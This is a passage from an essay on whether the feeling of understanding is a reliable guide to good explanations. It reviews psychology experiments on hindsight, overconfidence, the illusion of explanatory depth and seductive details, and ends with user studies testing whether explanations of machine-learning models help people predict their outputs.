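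The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to look for surprising moves after seeing a series of surprising solutions. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who search for such moves all the time, but they accept that it may account for part of the improvement. They had ruled out a similar problem with the weaker versions of AlphaZero by training some of them on random positions from its games, and those versions learned much less. They did not run the same comparison with the grandmasters. Each player studied different concepts, and a move counted as correct only if AlphaZero would have played it. If half of a larger group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, the difference between the halves would show how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

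## Whether the feeling of understanding can be trusted

After the grandmasters had studied AlphaZero's solutions, they had to solve new puzzles. Asking them whether they understood the program's ideas would have been a weaker test, because a player can feel he has grasped an idea and still choose the wrong move. The main argument against requiring explanations to be intelligible rests on such mistakes. If people often feel they understand when they don't, they may prefer a clear but false explanation to a true one.

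### A feeling that comes with false theories too

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argued that scientists and laypeople alike accept an explanation partly because it "feels right". Darwin found natural selection very satisfying and was correct, but the ancient physician Galen was presumably just as satisfied when he wrongly blamed melancholy on black bile. Since the feeling accompanies both true and false theories, Trout looked for its source in psychology and traced it to two biases.

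Hindsight is one reason to doubt the feeling of understanding. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People tended to remember giving better forecasts than they had, and after three to six months 84 per cent of them showed this bias. Anyone explaining an event is in a similar position, because they already know how it turned out.

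Trout describes a rude way to demonstrate the bias. You tell a colleague that, according to psychologists, each bystander is more likely to help a person in trouble when more people are present. The colleague will probably call this obvious and explain why it happens. You then reveal that the psychologists, John Darley and Bibb Latané, found the opposite.

The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff and two colleagues asked people about common causes of death and had them state the odds that their answers were right. Someone who gives odds of 100 to 1 expects about 1% of such answers to be wrong, but 27% were. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, 10 to 15% were wrong. Trout suggests that the same unjustified confidence leads people to stop looking for other explanations, so false theories persist.

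These figures support a weaker conclusion than Trout's. The people who gave the longest odds were right more often than those who gave odds of 100 to 1, so their confidence was some guide to their accuracy, though a much less reliable one than they thought. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, adds that Trout cites no studies of how people judge explanations, and that some psychologists dispute whether people are overconfident in general.

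In *Making sense of understanding*, de Regt (2004) replied to Trout by defending a pragmatic conception of understanding. He separated the feeling of understanding from the skill of using a theory, which a physicist can have with or without the feeling. Trout (2005) objected in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that de Regt had overlooked the distinction Trout drew between genuine and counterfeit understanding.

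They may disagree less than this exchange suggests. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* points out that both philosophers identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. Trout allows for understanding without any feeling of understanding. In one series of experiments, people listened to several speakers over a few days and later recognised words faster and more accurately in those speakers' voices. They hadn't noticed that they were learning the voices, but Trout counts their ability to recognise them as a form of understanding.

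De Regt distinguishes the feeling of understanding a theory from the skill of using it. Evidence that the feeling is unreliable is also a reason to doubt the skill, unless somebody tests the skill. A scientist who asks herself whether she can see what a theory implies may answer yes because the theory feels clear. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt defines intelligibility as the value that scientists attribute to the features of a theory that help them build models with it. If they misjudge how much those features help, they may call a theory intelligible when they can't use it well.

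### Zips and toilets

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published evidence that people misjudge their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants learned to use a seven-point scale, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation, rating their understanding again along the way. The first participants were 16 graduate students at Yale, and Rozenblit and Keil later tested other groups.

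Ylikoski reports that the ratings fell sharply across several studies and many participants were shocked by their own ignorance. Participants overestimated how well they understood mechanisms more than how well they knew national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. So this *illusion of explanatory depth* seems to be more than general overconfidence, which is why Ylikoski considers it better evidence than Trout's.

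Keil suggested several causes. People may mistake what they can see in an object for what they know about it, or learn what a part does and feel that they know how it does it. A driver who knows that the brakes stop the car may be unable to explain how pressing a pedal moves the brake pads. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that ordinary English encourages this confusion. Someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, easy access to search engines and AI systems may make matters worse if people count what they could look up as knowledge they already have.

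Ratings are usually thought to fall because people discover gaps in their knowledge of an item when they try to explain it. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, try to explain one of them, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the other devices as well as for the one explained, which complicates the usual account. The researchers found the same effect in two further experiments, with 327 and 264 people, that included control groups who explained nothing. For example, people who had tried to explain a zip reported knowing less about how snow forms.

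People who fail to explain how a zip works learn nothing new about snow, so part of the fall in their ratings of their own understanding is probably a general loss of confidence. Someone who does know how snow forms might therefore lower a rating that was correct. The ratings measure a feeling both before and after the explanation. The written explanations and the answers to questions about mechanisms are better evidence of what people know, because others can check them.

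Ylikoski offers reasons, but no experiments, to expect that scientists have the same illusion about their own subjects. Scientists think with the same kind of brain as everybody else, and they cannot check their explanation against an expert's when nobody yet knows the answer. Journals give detailed instructions for reporting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. Scientists also depend on colleagues in other fields, and they cannot judge how well those colleagues understand something from any feeling of their own.

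Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that scientists use formal models and preregister their studies, recording their hypotheses and plans before they see the results. Preregistration also guards against the hindsight that worried Trout, because a scientist who has written down a wrong prediction can't later claim to have expected the actual result.

### Irrelevant brains and empty reasons

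Some additions make an explanation more satisfying without making it better. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, followed by explanations. One finding was that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that they have trouble setting aside their own knowledge when imagining someone else's point of view. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes the design, in which good and bad explanations appeared with and without superfluous information about the brain. For this finding, the superfluous information was that brain scans pointed to a frontal lobe circuit known to be involved in self-knowledge.

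In the first experiment, 81 participants with no training in neuroscience rated the explanations from −3 to 3. Adding irrelevant brain information raised the average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16, but the average for good explanations barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.90. Students taking an introductory course in cognitive neuroscience were also susceptible. Experts were not, and they liked good explanations less when the irrelevant information was included.

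Even the untrained participants still preferred the good explanations, but the brain information cut the gap between their ratings of good and bad ones from 1.59 points to 0.74. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that in later work the effect did not depend on the explanation's length or on jargon. Weisberg's team tested only words, though some people cite their work as showing that pictures of brains are persuasive. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (2015) finds little evidence that such pictures have an unusual influence.

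An older experiment seems to show that people will accept a reason with no content. In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues approached 120 people about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. The experimenter gave either no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or an empty one (having to make copies). When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60 per cent agreed without a reason, 93 per cent with the empty reason and 94 per cent with the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, the figures were 24, 24 and 42 per cent.

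The empty reason therefore helped only with small favours, and the evidence for that comes from very few people. The 60 per cent were 9 of 15 people, and the 93 per cent were 14 of 15. In a partial replication that Valerie Folkes reported in 1985, people did pay attention to the reason. They were less willing to give way to somebody who just didn't want to wait than to somebody with a reason outside their control.

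*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites Langer's experiment as evidence that people prefer longer explanations. This overinterprets the experiment. Langer and colleagues recorded whether people let a stranger use the copier first, not whether they found the stranger's reason satisfying or felt that they understood anything, and they may have agreed out of politeness.

Simplicity also makes explanations satisfying, sometimes misleadingly. Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* reviews experiments in which people were given information about how common certain diseases were, and chose between explaining a patient's symptoms by one disease or by two. When the two explanations were equally likely, most people chose the single disease. Most did not choose the pair until it was ten times as likely. People who chose a simple but improbable explanation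 also tended to remember its disease as more common than it had been.

Preferring the simpler explanation is a less foolish mistake than being impressed by a mention of a brain circuit. Two rare diseases are usually less likely than one, so simplicity is a reasonable guide for someone who lacks better information. Lombrozo notes that when experimenters state the probability of each explanation, people choose the more likely one even if it involves two diseases. The danger is that the appeal of a simple explanation can outweigh the evidence against it.

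### What people will call an explanation

Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues, in *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, asked a different question, which was whether people require an explanation to be intelligible at all. They recruited 297 people online and excluded 38 who had already taken part. Each of the others read three stories about a scientist's account of the origin of life, colour experiences or gamma-ray bursts. The stories varied in whether the account was true and who could understand it. Participants then rated, from −3 to 3, how far they agreed that it was an explanation. The averages were:

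| The account in the story | People with five or more college science courses | People with fewer |
|---|---|---|
| True, and specialists can understand it | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Possibly true, and specialists can understand it | 0.97 | 1.31 |
| Seemed possible but turned out to be false | 0.09 | −0.14 |
| Only beings with better memories could understand it | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Only beings who think in extra dimensions could understand it | −0.36 | −0.24 |
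| A text too complex for anyone | −0.73 | −0.71 |
| A simulation too complex for anyone | −0.37 | −0.61 |
| A text about properties that nobody could conceive of | −1.10 | −0.86 |

Both groups rated the three accounts that nobody could ever understand lower than the true account that specialists could follow. The difference was statistically significant for all three among people with less science training, but only for the text about inconceivable properties among those with more. Braverman and colleagues used a strict significance threshold because they made 18 comparisons. They suggest that scientifically trained people may see complexity alone as less of a barrier, since scientists have many techniques for making complex systems easier to understand.

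The result fits poorly with the claim that a true list of causes is an explanation even if nobody could follow it, at least if the claim is about how most people use the word "explanation". For example, people would probably give the printout of the mammogram network a low rating. But Craver could reply that he is recommending a clearer use of the word, not describing the usual one.

The evidence that accuracy may be unnecessary is much weaker. In the group with more science training, the average rating was 0.77 for the true account and 0.09 for the false one, which was not a significant difference. But these averages come from only 26 and 22 ratings, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 1.8 points. That range includes the 1.43-point drop that was clearly significant in the other group, so the trained participants may care about truth just as much.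 They also did not clearly accept the false account as an explanation, since 0.09 is almost exactly neutral. Braverman and colleagues acknowledge that taking five college courses does not make someone a scientist.

### Predicting what a model will do

Experiments on whether people can use an explanation avoid many of these problems. In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether five ways of explaining the outputs of machine-learning models helped people predict what a model would do. They found clear improvements in very few cases. One method helped when the data came in a table, and another helped people predict how the output would change when the input changed. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

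If Hase and Bansal had collected only ratings, they could have recommended explanations that people liked but could not use. Evidence of such a gap between ratings and performance undermines satisfaction surveys more than anything in Trout's argument, because it concerns explanations themselves and compares people's opinions directly with what they can do.

In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published several preregistered experiments, with about 3,800 participants in total, on whether a simpler and more transparent model is easier to use. In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with or without help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either how it combined them or only its prediction. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave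 their own estimate.

People who could see the workings of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow its advice more closely when it was good. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see its workings were worse at correcting it than people who saw only the answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the workings had overloaded people with information.

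A person can predict a model's output perfectly and still miss its mistake. Suppose a model prices apartments by adding 300,000 dollars for each bathroom and 1,000 dollars for each square foot, then subtracting 200,000 dollars. It values a 700-square-foot apartment with one bathroom at 800,000 dollars, and the same apartment with three bathrooms at 1.4 million. Anyone who knows the rule can predict both prices with simple arithmetic. To notice the mistake in the second, they have to compare it with the housing market and ask whether two extra bathrooms in a small apartment are really worth 600,000 dollars.

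Language models' plain-language explanations of their own outputs have had mixed results. In 2025 Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues tested whether people could use a model's explanation of one output to predict its output for a related input. Suppose a model's explanation for leaving quotations out of a news summary is that it includes only the main events. A reader can then predict that its summary of a similar article won't contain quotations either. Explanations improved people's predictions about summaries but were much less satisfactory for medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues thought the test might suit tasks that depend on skill better than those that depend on knowledge. To predict a medical suggestion, a person may need to know which medical facts the model has, and an explanation of one answer need not reveal them.

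Trying to explain something can also help a person learn it, even when the explanation is wrong. Lombrozo describes a study in which some eighth-grade students explained a text about blood circulation to themselves while others read it twice. The students who explained it did better on a later test, although their explanations were often incorrect. Working out an explanation may expose a mistaken assumption, which the student can then correct. A teacher who judged the students only by their explanations would have underestimated how much they were learning.

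This evidence counts heavily against treating an explanation as intelligible because people find it clear or satisfying, or believe that they understand it. It is a much weaker objection to de Regt and Dieks's kind of intelligibility, as long as someone else tests whether a person can see what follows from a theory. The test also has to involve the task the person will actually face, since people in the apartment experiments who could predict the model well were not better at catching its errors. A phone company that wants to know whether its customers understand its credit rules should therefore test them rather than ask whether the explanation was clear. It could show them another applicant and ask whether the rules would lead to a refusal, and then show them a record with a wrong address and see whether they notice.
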